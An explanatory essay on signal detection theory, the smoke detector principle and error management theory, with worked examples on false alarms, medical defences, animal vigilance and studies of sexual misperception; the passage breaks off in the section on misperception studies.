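# Error Management Theory and the Smoke Detector Principle: How Many False Alarms Should We Accept?

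## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to flee, operate or evacuate, from unreliable evidence. It shows that when missing a danger is far worse than reacting to nothing, the best available detector will often go off when nothing is wrong. Two ideas from evolutionary science rest on that result. The smoke detector principle of the physician Randolph Nesse applies it to the body's defences, such as anxiety and coughing. The error management theory of the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applies it to human judgement. The same reasoning applies to public warnings, including warnings about artificial intelligence, although a public warning does little good unless people believe it.

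A walker on a path hears a rustle in the long grass. It is probably the wind, but it could be a snake. The walker can leap back or keep going, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | A snake is there | Only the wind |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker leaps back** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Walker keeps going** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Doctors call a false alarm a false positive and a miss a false negative, while statisticians call them Type I and Type II errors. The walker loses a moment's effort and perhaps some dignity in a false alarm, but may lose a leg in a miss. No rule for when to leap can eliminate both errors, because wind and snakes sometimes make exactly the same noise.

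### Noise, signal and sensitivity

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts from a similar scene, a foggy night on which someone may or may not be approaching. The observer combines the faint footsteps and the dim outline into a single number, x, the strength of the evidence. The theory treats x as random because it varies from one occasion to the next even when the situation is the same. Two bell curves on the same axis describe this variation. One shows how often each value of x occurs when there is only harmless noise. The other, further to the right, shows how often each value occurs when the danger (the "signal") is real. Where the curves overlap, the evidence is ambiguous, and trying harder to interpret it will not help.

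So the observer needs a threshold, a value of x above which to respond. The area under the danger curve to the right of the threshold is the hit rate, and the area under the noise curve to the right of it is the false-alarm rate. Both rates rise as the threshold moves left and fall as it moves right.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in units of their standard deviation. Researchers cannot see the curves, but they can calculate d′ from behaviour: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why this is useful with the example of two imaginary people who take a memory test in which half the faces are ones they saw earlier. One recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other scores 98% and 50%.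 The first person gets more answers right, 84% to 74%, but both have a d′ of 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person says yes on weaker evidence.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve that climbs from the bottom left corner (never respond) to the top right (always respond). Engineers named it the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, because the theory began in electronics. Changing the threshold moves the observer along the curve, while raising d′ moves the observer to a different curve that bows closer to the top left corner, where every danger sets off the alarm and nothing else does.

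Wixted traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that random noise in the nervous system makes the same weight feel heavier on one trial than on another. The modern theory took shape in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. There, according to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out the mathematics of ideal signal detectors, and Spike Tanner applied it to psychophysics, the measurement of sensation. An award citation, the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, credits Swets with borrowing the idea from radar experts of the Second World War and adapting it to human decisions. Swets and David Green wrote the standard textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in 1966, and Haselton and her colleagues cite it for the rule derived next.

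### Where the threshold should go

Suppose that a leap carries a loss of 1 unit for the walker and always prevents a bite, and that a bite carries a loss of 100. Leaping at the wind is then 1 unit worse than walking past it, which is the extra loss from a false alarm. Being bitten is 100 − 1 = 99 units worse than leaping successfully, which is the extra loss from a miss. Nothing else about the four outcomes matters because, as Haselton and Nettle point out in *The Paranoid Optimist*, any benefit of being right can be counted as a loss from being wrong.

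Having heard the evidence x, the walker does better on average by leaping when

P(signal | x) × extra cost of a miss > P(noise | x) × extra cost of a false alarm.

Here P(signal | x) means the probability of danger given that evidence. Dividing through turns this into a condition on the odds:

P(signal | x) / P(noise | x) > extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss.

Bayes' rule splits the odds on the left into two factors. One is the odds before any evidence came in, P(signal)/P(noise), which the base rate fixes. The other is the likelihood ratio, p(x | signal)/p(x | noise): how many times likelier this exact rustle is from a snake than from the wind. On the picture of the two curves, it is the height of the danger curve at x divided by the height of the noise curve. Moving the base rate to the right-hand side gives the rule: respond when

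likelihood ratio > [P(noise) / P(signal)] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss].

Peterson, Birdsall and W. C. Fox derived this rule in 1954. The two factors on the right can have opposite effects, since rarer dangers raise the threshold and more harmful misses lower it. Landy observes that airport baggage screeners and radiologists face both rare dangers and harmful misses. For bell curves of equal width, the threshold lies exactly d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the peak of the noise curve, where β is the right-hand side of the rule.

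The same rule is easier to use as a break-even probability, the probability of danger at which leaping and not leaping have the same expected cost:

break-even probability = extra cost of a false alarm / (extra cost of a false alarm + extra cost of a miss).

For the walker, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Leaping always brings a loss of 1, while staying put brings an expected loss of 100 times the probability of a snake, so leaping is better whenever that probability is above 1%. This version of the threshold has no separate term for the base rate because the walker's probability already includes it, and it is easy to count it twice by mistake.

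Even specialists confuse the two versions. Haselton and Nettle imagine an animal in a place with nine sticks to every snake, where a needless retreat does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50. If both errors were equally harmful, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9 before the animal should retreat. With a miss at 50, the required ratio falls to 9 × 1/50, or about 0.18, so the animal should retreat even from something that looks five times more like a stick than like a snake. Haselton and Nettle describe this as a case in which a stick is over five times more likely, given the evidence, but that figure reflects only the likelihood ratio. When the nine sticks per snake are included, the odds at this threshold are 50 to 1 against a snake, which makes the case for accepting false alarms considerably stronger than they suggested.

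### False-alarm rate and false-alarm share

Let the walker hear 1,000 rustles over the years, 10 of them snakes, with a d′ of 2. The base rate contributes a factor of 99 to the rule and the costs contribute 1/99, so the required likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The best threshold is then midway between the curves, with the same 84% of hits and 16% of false alarms as in Wixted's first example. In whole numbers:

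| | 10 snakes | 990 harmless rustles |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaps back** | 8 | 157 |
| **Keeps going** | 2 | 833 |

The false-alarm rate is the proportion of harmless cases that set off the alarm, here 157 out of 990, or 16%. The false-alarm share is the proportion of alarms that are false, here 157 out of 165, or 95%. Both figures describe the same walker's leaps, but people who hear only the first will think the walker fairly sensible, while those who hear only the second will think the walker extremely anxious.

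The false-alarm rate depends on the walker's sensitivity and threshold, while the share of alarms that are false also depends on the base rate. If half of all rustles came from snakes, the same sensitivity and threshold would produce a share of 16%. A high share is therefore poor evidence by itself that a detector is bad or badly set.

With 157 false alarms, the walker loses about 324 units in all from leaps and the occasional bite. The walker would lose 1,000 units by never leaping, and the same by leaping every time. A walker who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would set a far stricter threshold, spot about one snake in ten and hardly ever leap at the wind. That walker would make fewer than 10 mistakes instead of about 159, but would lose about 904 units.

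Even when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, there is a limit to how many false alarms are justified. Under the optimal rule, the walker leaps only when the probability of danger is at least the break-even value, so in the long run at most 99% of leaps can be false alarms. A higher share would mean the walker leaps too readily. At the best threshold the share is 95%, below that limit because most leaps follow a rustle somewhat more convincing than the faintest one worth leaping at.

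Real records show the same divergence. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. The counts appear in *Finley Tornados*, a web page from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre. Of 2,803 forecasts, 100 were for a tornado, of which 28 were correct and 72 were false alarms. Another 23 tornadoes struck where Finley had forecast none. The false-alarm share was 72%, while the false-alarm rate was 72 out of 2,752 tornado-free cases, or 2.6%. Finley advertised an accuracy above 95%. A critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, but this would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

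Meteorologists call the share the "false alarm ratio" and the rate the "false alarm rate", which are easy to confuse. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article in which the same researchers had mixed up the two. It also reports that 10 of the 26 articles that used the terms in American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007 did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

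Often only one of the numbers is available. Glahn (2005) notes that the table for tornado warnings is incomplete. It lacks the correct rejections, because nobody knows how many times a forecaster rightly issued no warning. Without that count, we can calculate the false-alarm share but not the false-alarm rate. The same problem arises wherever people remember the alarms but don't count the uneventful days.

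### Moving the threshold or improving the evidence

Haselton and Buss (2000) write in *Error Management Theory* that making one error less likely necessarily makes the other more likely. This holds only while sensitivity stays fixed.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) compares two radiologists screening for breast cancer, one who acts when the probability of cancer reaches 5% and one who acts at 2%. In its illustration, the stricter radiologist catches 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy women. The more lenient one catches 95% and raises a false alarm for 50%, which means 15 more cancers found per 100 women who have the disease and 30 more false alarms per 100 who do not. The formula for d′ gives roughly 1.7 for the stricter radiologist and 1.6 for the more lenient one, so they are on practically the same curve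 and differ in their threshold. If these thresholds are break-even probabilities, 5% implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% implies that it is 49 times as bad. Whether either ratio is right depends on values and consequences, not on skill at reading X-rays.

Better evidence can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Swets and colleagues also describe an experiment in which general radiologists read mammograms twice, once in their usual way and once with a checklist of telling features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the aid raised hits from 67% to 80%. Alternatively, the radiologists could have kept their hits at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. For 1,000 patients at a referral hospital where 32% have cancer, that means 42 more cancers found, 82 fewer false alarms, or a smaller improvement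 in both.

The walker would benefit too. If d′ were 3 instead of 2 and everything else stayed the same, false alarms would fall from 157 to about 66 and misses from 1.6 to 0.7, but 88% of the leaps would still be false alarms. When danger is rare and misses do great harm, most alarms are false even with a much better detector.

Swets and colleagues wanted professions to calculate their thresholds openly, and found that few did. Commercial weather forecasters had used the formula for more than 25 years. But makers of HIV tests set their thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although discarding good blood and alarming a healthy person do different harm. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the harm from each kind of error stayed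 the same, that range would move the best likelihood-ratio threshold from about 3,000 to nearly 1. Among company employees, about 3 in 1,000 of whom were infected, estimates from 1991 implied that only 13% of those who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test carried the virus, and the rest were false alarms. One drug company turned down software that would have let doctors choose a suitable threshold for its test.

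Landy reports evidence that people choose bad thresholds when the base rate is far from even, as it is for most serious dangers, so intuition is a poor substitute for the formula. But a good threshold can arise without anyone calculating it. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, apply the same theory to prey animals that must either flee or keep feeding. In their model, natural selection sets the threshold, which they call "gullible" when it is low and "fastidious" when it is high.

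## The smoke detector principle

Vomiting involves a trade-off similar to the prey animal's choice between fleeing and feeding. A toxin in the blood may have come from something in the stomach, and vomiting gets rid of whatever is left there. An animal that vomits when there is no poison wastes some energy and a meal, but one that keeps poison down may die. Nesse and Williams, in *Evolution and the Origins of Disease* (1998), argue that natural selection therefore tends to give defences like this "hair triggers". They named the idea after the household smoke alarm, because one sensitive enough to wake a sleeping family in any fire will also go off over burnt toast.

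Nesse came to the idea through a medical puzzle. Pain, cough, fever, nausea and anxiety are useful. People born unable to feel pain, for example, usually die by early adulthood, partly because they never feel the discomfort that makes others shift position, and their joints deteriorate. Yet doctors block these defences with drugs every day, usually without harm. Nesse says he thought about this for several years before he saw that signal detection theory could explain it. He "could not at first believe" his calculations, in which false alarms vastly outnumbered responses to real danger. *Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994), a paper on anxiety disorders, says that against a great danger, many needless alarms may do less harm than one missed response. Nesse dates the first clear statement of the principle to *Why We Get Sick*, his book with the evolutionary biologist Williams, published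 the same year. He also calls it a restatement of Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief a good bet, because so much is at stake.

### The rule and the impala

The fullest version of the argument is in a 2005 paper. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. The noise is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. Running away costs 300 kilocalories (kcal), and an attack on an impala that hasn't run does damage worth 300,000 kcal on average. Let CD be the cost of the defence, CH the cost of the harm and p(H) the probability that the noise means harm. The impala should run whenever

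p(H) > CD/CH,

which here is 300/300,000, or 0.1%. This is the break-even probability again, for a response that costs the same whether or not the danger is real. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives a shorter version in which fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack 10,000, so that the threshold is 1%. (Anyone comparing the two papers should know that CD stands for the cost of the defence in 2005 and the cost of the danger in 2018.)

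The rule works only if CH means the harm that the response *prevents*, which may be much less than the harm that the danger does. Before simplifying, Nesse says that the defence is worthwhile when CD is less than the harm without the defence minus the harm with it. If the lion still catches a running impala half the time, running prevents 150,000 kcal of damage on average, and the threshold doubles to 0.2%. If the lion catches 99 runners in 100, running prevents only 3,000 kcal, and the impala should run only when a lion is at least 10% likely. If running never works, the impala should save its energy even when it can see the lion.

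A single response may also protect against several dangers. According to Nesse (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, it is then worthwhile if the total expected harm it prevents, across all the dangers, exceeds the harm caused by responding. A 0.05% chance of a lion would not make our impala run, since running would save only 150 kcal on average. A 1% chance of a lesser predator, from which running saves 20,000 kcal, would not be enough either, because the average saving is 200 kcal. But if the same noise indicates both chances, the total is 350 kcal and the impala should run.

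Nesse himself doubts that caution is justified in one familiar case. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is less than 1 in 100,000. Losing one parking space matters little, but the losses add up over decades and across every hydrant, and he suspects that towns would be safer if they put in parking meters and gave the money to the fire department. Judging a precaution requires multiplying the harm of the disaster by its probability, and the burden of the precaution by how often it is taken.

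Nobody really has the numbers needed to calculate the threshold for the body's defences. Nesse and Williams wrote that needless vomiting uses "only a few calories", while Nesse in 2005 supposed an average of 500 kcal. Both figures, like those for the impala, are meant to illustrate the reasoning. But the threshold is a ratio, so a hundredfold difference in the estimated calories changes it a hundredfold. Calories are also a poor measure of the harm of death, because natural selection depends on effects on reproduction. Nesse concedes that the effect of *not* fleeing is hard to estimate because it depends on how common predators are, what different degrees of exposure do, and how easily the particular animal can escape.

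### How many of the responses are false?

People remember the impala example for Nesse's statement that, out of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold", 999 will be false alarms and one will be from an actual predator. This is correct for a noise just loud enough to make the impala run. Over all its flights, at most 99.9% will be false alarms, just as 99% was the maximum for the walker, because the impala also runs from louder noises that are more likely to be lions. In the 2018 version, Nesse drops the qualification and concludes from a threshold of 1% that "99% of responses will be false alarms".

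How far the true share lies below the ceiling depends on the base rate and d′. The table below shows Nesse's four cases, recalculated from his payoffs, and a fifth case added here, in which danger is present in 0.1% of cues. The payoffs are as follows: a response costs 1 unit whether or not there is danger, a miss costs the full harm, and a correct rejection costs nothing. The distribution of harmless cues peaks at 0 and that of dangerous cues at d′. The last column gives the average cost per cue at the best threshold. Responding to every cue would cost 1.00 per cue in all five cases.

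| Danger present in | Cost of a miss | d′ | Best threshold | Dangers missed | False-alarm rate | False-alarm share | Cost per cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of cues | 10 | 2 | −0.10 | 1.8% | 54% | 35% | 0.85 |
| 50% of cues | 1,000 | 2 | −2.45 | 0.0004% | 99.3% | 50% | 0.999 |
| 10% of cues | 1,000 | 2 | −1.35 | 0.04% | 91% | 89% | 0.96 |
| 10% of cues | 1,000 | 4 | +0.82 | 0.07% | 21% | 65% | 0.36 |
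| 0.1% of cues | 1,000 | 2 | +1.00 | 16% | 16% | 99.5% | 0.32 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, as in the impala example, and danger is present in half of all cues, nearly every harmless cue triggers a response. Yet only half of the responses are false alarms, rather than 99.9%, because half of the cues are dangerous. When danger is present in 10% of cues, the share of false alarms is 89%. It comes close to 99.9% only when danger is about as rare as the response threshold, roughly 1 in 1,000.

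Nesse's false-alarm rate of 57.9% and share of 37%, for the case where a miss loses 10 units, need correcting because they rest on a required likelihood ratio of 1/11. On his payoffs, a needless response is 1 unit worse than staying put, and a miss is 10 − 1 = 9 units worse than responding, so the ratio should be 1/9. Adding the 1 unit for responding to the 10 for a miss, instead of subtracting it, produces 1/11. The error makes little difference here and even less when a miss loses 1,000 units.

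The other correction changes a conclusion. In a case where 10% of cues signal danger and a miss costs 1,000, Nesse raises d′ from 2 to 4 and writes that the threshold and the false-alarm rate "stay the same". In fact the best threshold moves from −1.35 to +0.82, and the false-alarm rate falls from 91% to 21%. His other figures for this case, 0.07% of dangers missed and a false-alarm share of 65%, are right, but they require the threshold to move. At the old threshold, the more sensitive detector would miss fewer dangers than before, not more. So the error is in his sentence, not his calculation. But his remark that better sensitivity "improves things only a little" is hard to defend, because the average cost per cue drops from 0.96 to 0.36. A perfect detector would bring it to 0.10, so doubling d′ closes about 70% of the gap.

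A d′ of 2 served the walker on the path quite well but is nearly useless here, because the probability of danger is already 10% before the animal hears anything, a hundred times the break-even value. The animal should stay only if the noise it hears is more than 111 times likelier when the source is harmless than when it is a predator. With a d′ of 2, fewer than one harmless noise in ten meets that threshold, so the animal runs from almost everything and does little better than if it ran from every noise. With a d′ of 4, about four harmless noises in five meet it.

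An animal in this position saves only 0.04 units per cue by using the best threshold for its weak detector instead of responding every time. Doubling its sensitivity saves another 0.60. Better detection therefore helps far more than fine-tuning the threshold, but the animal must reset the threshold to get most of the benefit. With a d′ of 4 and the old threshold of −1.35, its loss would fall only to 0.92 units per cue. A threshold that is too strict can also do great harm. At a d′ of 2, an animal that put it halfway between the two curves would miss 16% of dangers and lose about 16 units per cue, sixteen times what it would lose by responding every time.

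A weak detector is also useful when danger is rare. If only one cue in 1,000 is dangerous, the animal starts exactly at the break-even probability, so even modest evidence is enough to decide its response, and a d′ of 2 cuts the expected loss to 0.32. Constant alarm is close to the best available policy only when the probability of danger is far above break-even before any evidence arrives.

In 2018 Nesse was more favourable to better information, noting that it can reduce false alarms "without compromising safety". In the example above, raising the animal's d′ to 4 would let it keep its miss rate at 0.04% while cutting its false-alarm rate from 91% to 26%. The best threshold lowers the false-alarm rate slightly further, to 21%, because the benefit of fewer needless responses outweighs the harm from the few extra missed dangers.

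### Defences that come in degrees

Vomiting is all-or-nothing, but Nesse treats fever, pain, coughing and most anxiety as defences that vary in degree, so a yes-or-no threshold is the wrong model for them. He assumes that the first increments of defence do the most good. For example, coughing twice an hour may clear much of a bronchial infection, while coughing four times an hour takes twice the energy but probably doesn't clear twice as much.

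In his simplest version, a defence at level L has a cost of 0.05 × L, and the remaining harm is 1/(L + 0.1). The best level minimises the sum of the two. At that level, marginal cost equals marginal benefit, so a small increase in defence would add as much cost as the harm it prevented. Here the best level is about 4.4, where the cost of the defence and the remaining harm are each about 0.22.

Nesse shows that this equality between the harm a defence does and the harm that remains is not a general rule. If merely switching on the defence does a fixed harm of 1, the best level is still 4.4, but the defence now does 1.22 of harm and the remaining harm is 0.22. A patient in that state would reasonably feel that the defence was worse than the disease. But the defence should be compared with the illness it prevented, which nobody can observe. With no defence at all, the harm in this example would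 be 10.

Marks and Nesse had already applied the same reasoning to fear in 1994. A little anxiety provides a lot of protection, but each further increase adds less. A grazing deer that lifts its head every few seconds to look for predators has less time to eat, mate and look after its young, while one that hardly ever looks up has more time to eat but is more likely to be killed. Selection should favor more fearfulness only until the harm from extra fear outweighs the benefit of the extra protection.

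Real bodies do not hit the best level of defence exactly, and an error in one direction can do much more harm than an equal error in the other. In Nesse's example, a defence three units below the best level adds 0.31 to the total cost, about five times the 0.06 added by a defence three units above it. If the body missed its target by three units equally often in each direction, the best target would rise from 4.4 to about 6.3. Such a body would, on average, produce more pain or coughing than it needed, even if it never reacted to a harmless cue. This excess is separate from the excess caused by false alarms, though a patient would find the two hard to tell apart.

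The same reasoning can justify less defence as well as more. A higher fever helps against infection up to a point, but above a certain temperature seizures become likely and the fever does much more harm. Overshooting is then much worse than undershooting, so the body should aim below the temperature that would be ideal if it had perfect control. Diarrhoea has a similar limit, because it can kill by dehydration. Marks and Nesse add coughing, which in excess can cause a brain haemorrhage. The principle therefore predicts excessive defence only where too much does less harm than too little, and for some defences that depends on how strongly the body is already responding.

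### What the principle tells doctors

If most bouts of vomiting or anxiety are responses to little or no danger, then stopping one with a drug will usually do no harm. Nesse and Williams compare using such drugs to taking the battery out of a smoke alarm, which seems sensible until there is a fire.

This explains why blocking defences so often turns out well, but it doesn't show that blocking them is wise. For the animal with a d′ of 2 that meets danger in 10% of cues, 89% of responses are false alarms. A drug that stopped one of those responses would save 1 unit but bring an 11% chance of losing 1,000. The patient would be fine nearly nine times in ten, so the doctor would grow more confident in a disastrous policy. If natural selection has set a defence well, every response is justified by the evidence available to the body at the time, including the many that prove unnecessary. To overrule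 the defence, a doctor needs either information the body lacks or a goal other than reproductive success.

Often a doctor does know more. Nesse thinks it is reasonable to block the fever and discomfort of an ordinary cold, and more generally to block a defence when other defences give enough protection or something harmless has set it off. Mechanisms that worked well in the past can also respond wrongly to modern illnesses. When a failing heart cannot move enough blood, the drop in pressure makes the kidneys retain fluid, which strains the heart further. For most of evolutionary history, low pressure would nearly always have meant dehydration, so retaining fluid was the right response. In heart failure, doctors prescribe diuretics to remove the extra fluid.

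Patients also have their own aims, which can differ from what selection favours. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, stress that selection shapes bodies to maximise reproduction, not health, long life or freedom from pain. Blocking the fever of chickenpox prolongs the illness only slightly, according to Nesse, and many people would gladly accept that trade. When a defence is graded, a doctor can also reduce a response that is stronger than the situation requires without eliminating it.

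Blocking a defence does sometimes cause harm, though. Nesse and Williams describe a study in which people with diarrhoea caused by *Shigella* bacteria stayed ill longer and were more likely to have complications if they took an antidiarrhoeal drug than if they took a placebo. Suppressing a patient's cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia. Nesse and Schulkin report that people with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster. In 2005 Nesse complained that the studies doctors needed to make many of these decisions did not exist, even though they would be simple to carry out. Doctors knew that they shouldn't treat *Shigella* infections with antidiarrhoeals, but not whether the same was true of ordinary traveller's diarrhoea. Nobody knew how blocking fever affected the course of influenza, or whether drying up a runny nose prolonged a cold. The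 smoke detector principle is a reason to run such trials, but it can't predict the result of any one of them.

Nesse warns of two opposite mistakes. One, the "clinician's illusion", is mistaking a defence for the disease, as when a doctor regards fever only as something to bring down. The other is assuming that defences are always useful and withholding relief on theoretical grounds. He thinks it essential that doctors avoid this second mistake, because so much of the suffering is unnecessary in the particular case.

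Extending the principle to other responses requires knowing what each response prevents. Patten (2018), in *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders*, models depression as an all-or-nothing defence that severe life events set off. When an undefended severe event does ten times as much harm as a depressive episode, the best threshold depends on how common such events are. When the two are equally harmful, the stricter threshold is always better. The rule p(H) > CD/CH predicts this, because a response that does as much harm as it prevents is never worth making. But the model assumes that becoming depressed removes the harm of a severe event, and Patten does not try to establish that it does. It is easy to say what vomiting prevents, but there are several competing theories of what depression prevents, and without an answer we cannot give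 CH a value.

### Measurements in animals and people

Nesse admitted in 2005 that he had been "unable to find actual data" on how cues of danger and harmless noise are distributed for any biological defence. Without those distributions, nobody can calculate d′ or the best threshold, or check whether a real defence is set at the level the theory predicts. He could only reason from everyday experience. The body's alarms do not go off all the time, so danger and noise must usually be distinguishable. But many people feel a great deal of anxiety with no danger in sight, so for some threats the two may overlap considerably.

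There is some evidence that too little defence is harmful. Nesse and Williams describe a 1992 experiment by Lee Dugatkin, who sorted guppies by how they reacted to a smallmouth bass. Timid fish hid, ordinary ones swam away, and bold ones stayed where they were and looked at the bass. After each group had spent 60 hours in a tank with a bass, 40% of the timid fish were still alive, compared with 15% of the ordinary ones and none of the bold ones. But because every tank contained a bass, hiding was never a false alarm, and the experiment couldn't measure what guppies lose by being timid when there is no danger. Similarly, the early deaths of people who cannot feel pain show that some pain is much better than none, but they don't show that the normal amount is right.

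Field biologists have counted false alarms directly. *False alarms and information transmission in grouping animals* (Gray and Webster, 2023) compiles their counts for birds. More than half of greylag geese's alarmed retreats from land to water were false alarms. The proportion was 73.6% for the escape flights of the Guianan cock-of-the-rock, more than 75% for those of redshanks and semipalmated sandpipers (both small wading birds), and 81% for the alarm calls of willow tits, which call at most large flying objects, including aeroplanes. Semipalmated sandpipers made about 60 false-alarm flights an hour. The loss is not always small, since a false alarm kept the geese from feeding for 19 minutes on average.

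These figures confirm that false alarms can outnumber true ones in nature, but they barely constrain the cost ratio. If willow tits set their threshold perfectly, a false-alarm share of 81% means that the average probability of danger when they call is 19%. The threshold can't be higher than that average, so when the danger is real, a call must prevent at least five times the harm it causes, but the ratio could be 6 or 6,000. The counts also don't show that the threshold is well set, because an over-anxious bird would have a high share of false alarms too. Most of the counts come from flocks, in which one bird's mistake can set off the rest, so they reflect copying as well as each bird's own threshold.

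A better test is whether false alarms rise and fall when the theory predicts. Beauchamp (2010), in *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers*, watched sandpipers over two years at a migration stopover. He chose birds resting at high tide, which lose no feeding time when they flee, so a false alarm mainly wastes the energy of the flight. False alarms were more frequent in dim light, when threats are harder to identify. They were less frequent later in the stopover, when the birds had doubled their weight and needed more energy to fly. The theory predicts both changes. Beauchamp considered whether the birds had got used to harmless disturbances, which could explain the decline over time but not the effect of light. Larger flocks also had more false alarms, but falcons attacked larger flocks more often, so the effect of size is difficult to isolate.

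The evidence for humans is thinner. Salali, Uysal and Bevan (2021), in *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic*, surveyed 5,023 people in Britain and Turkey during the first wave of COVID-19. Those who were more anxious about the pandemic reported taking more precautions, such as staying at home and avoiding crowds. The correlation was about 0.2 in both countries, so anxiety accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in caution. Respondents reported how anxious they felt at the time of the survey but how they had behaved when the epidemic began, so anxiety was measured after the behaviour it is supposed to have caused. Salali and colleagues also did not record who fell ill. They cite an earlier finding that adolescents with more anxious temperaments were less likely to die in accidents later in life. That finding does concern survival, but it doesn't show how many needless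 worries accompanied each accident avoided.

Nesse thought that physiological defences would be easier to study than flight. Researchers could give animals increasing doses of a bacterial toxin and record the fever at each dose, or give them increasing doses of a gut toxin and record the vomiting. He suspected that drug-screening records might already contain usable data. Such experiments would show how strong a cue must be before the body responds. To judge whether that threshold is right, researchers would also need to measure how often doses of that size occur in ordinary life, how many of them do harm, and how much of that harm the response prevents.

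## Error management theory: cautious action or distorted belief

A body can run a fever without any belief about the toxin that triggered it, but a walker who leaps back from a rustle has some belief about what made the sound. An onlooker cannot tell what that belief is. The walker may think a snake is probably there, or may think it is probably the wind and leap anyway because a bite would be much worse than a wasted leap. Error management theory is about judgement, so it matters which of these natural selection has produced.

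### Reading the other sex

Error management theory concerns judgements that our ancestors had to make repeatedly from unreliable evidence. It assumes that one of the two possible errors consistently did more damage to reproduction than the other, for long enough for natural selection to respond. Under those conditions, Haselton and Buss argue, selection favoured people whose judgement was biased towards the less harmful error, even if they made more errors in total. They think it "exceedingly unlikely" that the two errors ever did equal damage, so they expect such biases throughout human psychology.

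Nobody can measure how much harm a mistake did a hundred thousand years ago, so researchers can test the theory only if they state which error was worse before collecting data. Otherwise, they could explain any bias by assuming whatever harms would have produced it. Haselton and Buss argued in advance that an ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested in him wasted some time and effort on courtship, while one who failed to notice real interest lost a chance to reproduce. They therefore predicted that men would overestimate women's sexual interest, as earlier studies had already suggested. They also argued that a woman who trusted a man who then left could end up raising a child alone, while doubting a man who meant to stay might only have made him try harder. This led to a new prediction, that women would underestimate men's commitment.

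In Haselton and Buss's first study, 217 undergraduates rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments. Women agreed more than men, averaging 4.52 against 3.96, but the sexes did not differ significantly on statements about women's commitment. The students also rated how much sexual interest people show by actions such as smiling at someone at a party or going to a bar alone. Men gave higher ratings than women, 3.70 against 3.39, whether the person acting was a woman or a man. This may only mean that men see more sexual interest in everyone. Haselton and Buss also point out that every statement about commitment described avoiding it, and that the questions about men always came first.

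The second study, with 289 undergraduates, varied the order and added more neutral questions. In one part, students imagined someone they had been on a few casual dates with, and judged what 15 acts, from holding hands to buying expensive jewellery, would show about that person's intentions. On a scale from −3 to +3, women rated men's interest in commitment at 1.21, while men rated their own at 1.65. Men rated women's sexual interest at 1.02, while women rated their own at 0.13.

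However, self-reports are a doubtful standard because a woman may understate her own sexual interest to protect her reputation. She may also overstate other women's interest because they are rivals. Haselton and Buss reasoned that the truth should lie between women's reports about themselves and their reports about other women, so they collected both in another part of the study.

| What students rated (−3 to +3) | Rating by the other sex | Same sex, about others | Same sex, about themselves |
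|---|---|---|---|
| Women's sexual interest | 0.12 | −0.34 | −1.69 |
| Men's commitment | −1.27 | −0.99 | 0.55 |
| Men's sexual interest | 1.01 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Women's commitment | 1.29 | 1.17 | 2.04 |

In the first two rows, the other sex's rating falls outside both standards in the predicted direction, and in the last two it falls between them. The theory's prediction of this pattern is impressive, but the two standards are far apart. Women's ratings of themselves and of other women differ by 1.35 points, while men's ratings exceed the nearer of the two by only 0.46. For men's commitment, the standards differ by 1.54, and women's ratings fall 0.28 below the nearer one. Men's apparent error could disappear if women understate their ratings a little even when they describe other women.

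Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would judge their own sisters' sexual interest accurately, since men lose nothing by missing it. The 59 men with a suitable sister did rate her interest lower, at −1.03 compared with 0.02 for other women. But 72 women rated their brothers at −0.50, compared with 1.37 for other men. The rating for brothers was lower than men's ratings of themselves, which nobody had predicted. Perhaps people don't like to think of their siblings in that way. Haselton and Buss concede this and suggest that a better test would be whether men also overestimate the interest of women past childbearing age, which the theory predicts they don't.

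### Strangers for three minutes

Questionnaires about imaginary dates provide limited evidence, and later researchers studied people who met in person. In the dissertation *Sexual misperception*, men overestimated women's interest and women underestimated men's, and a second study replicated both results. Women's underestimation is hard to reconcile with Haselton and Buss's data, in which women rated men's sexual interest above men's own reports.

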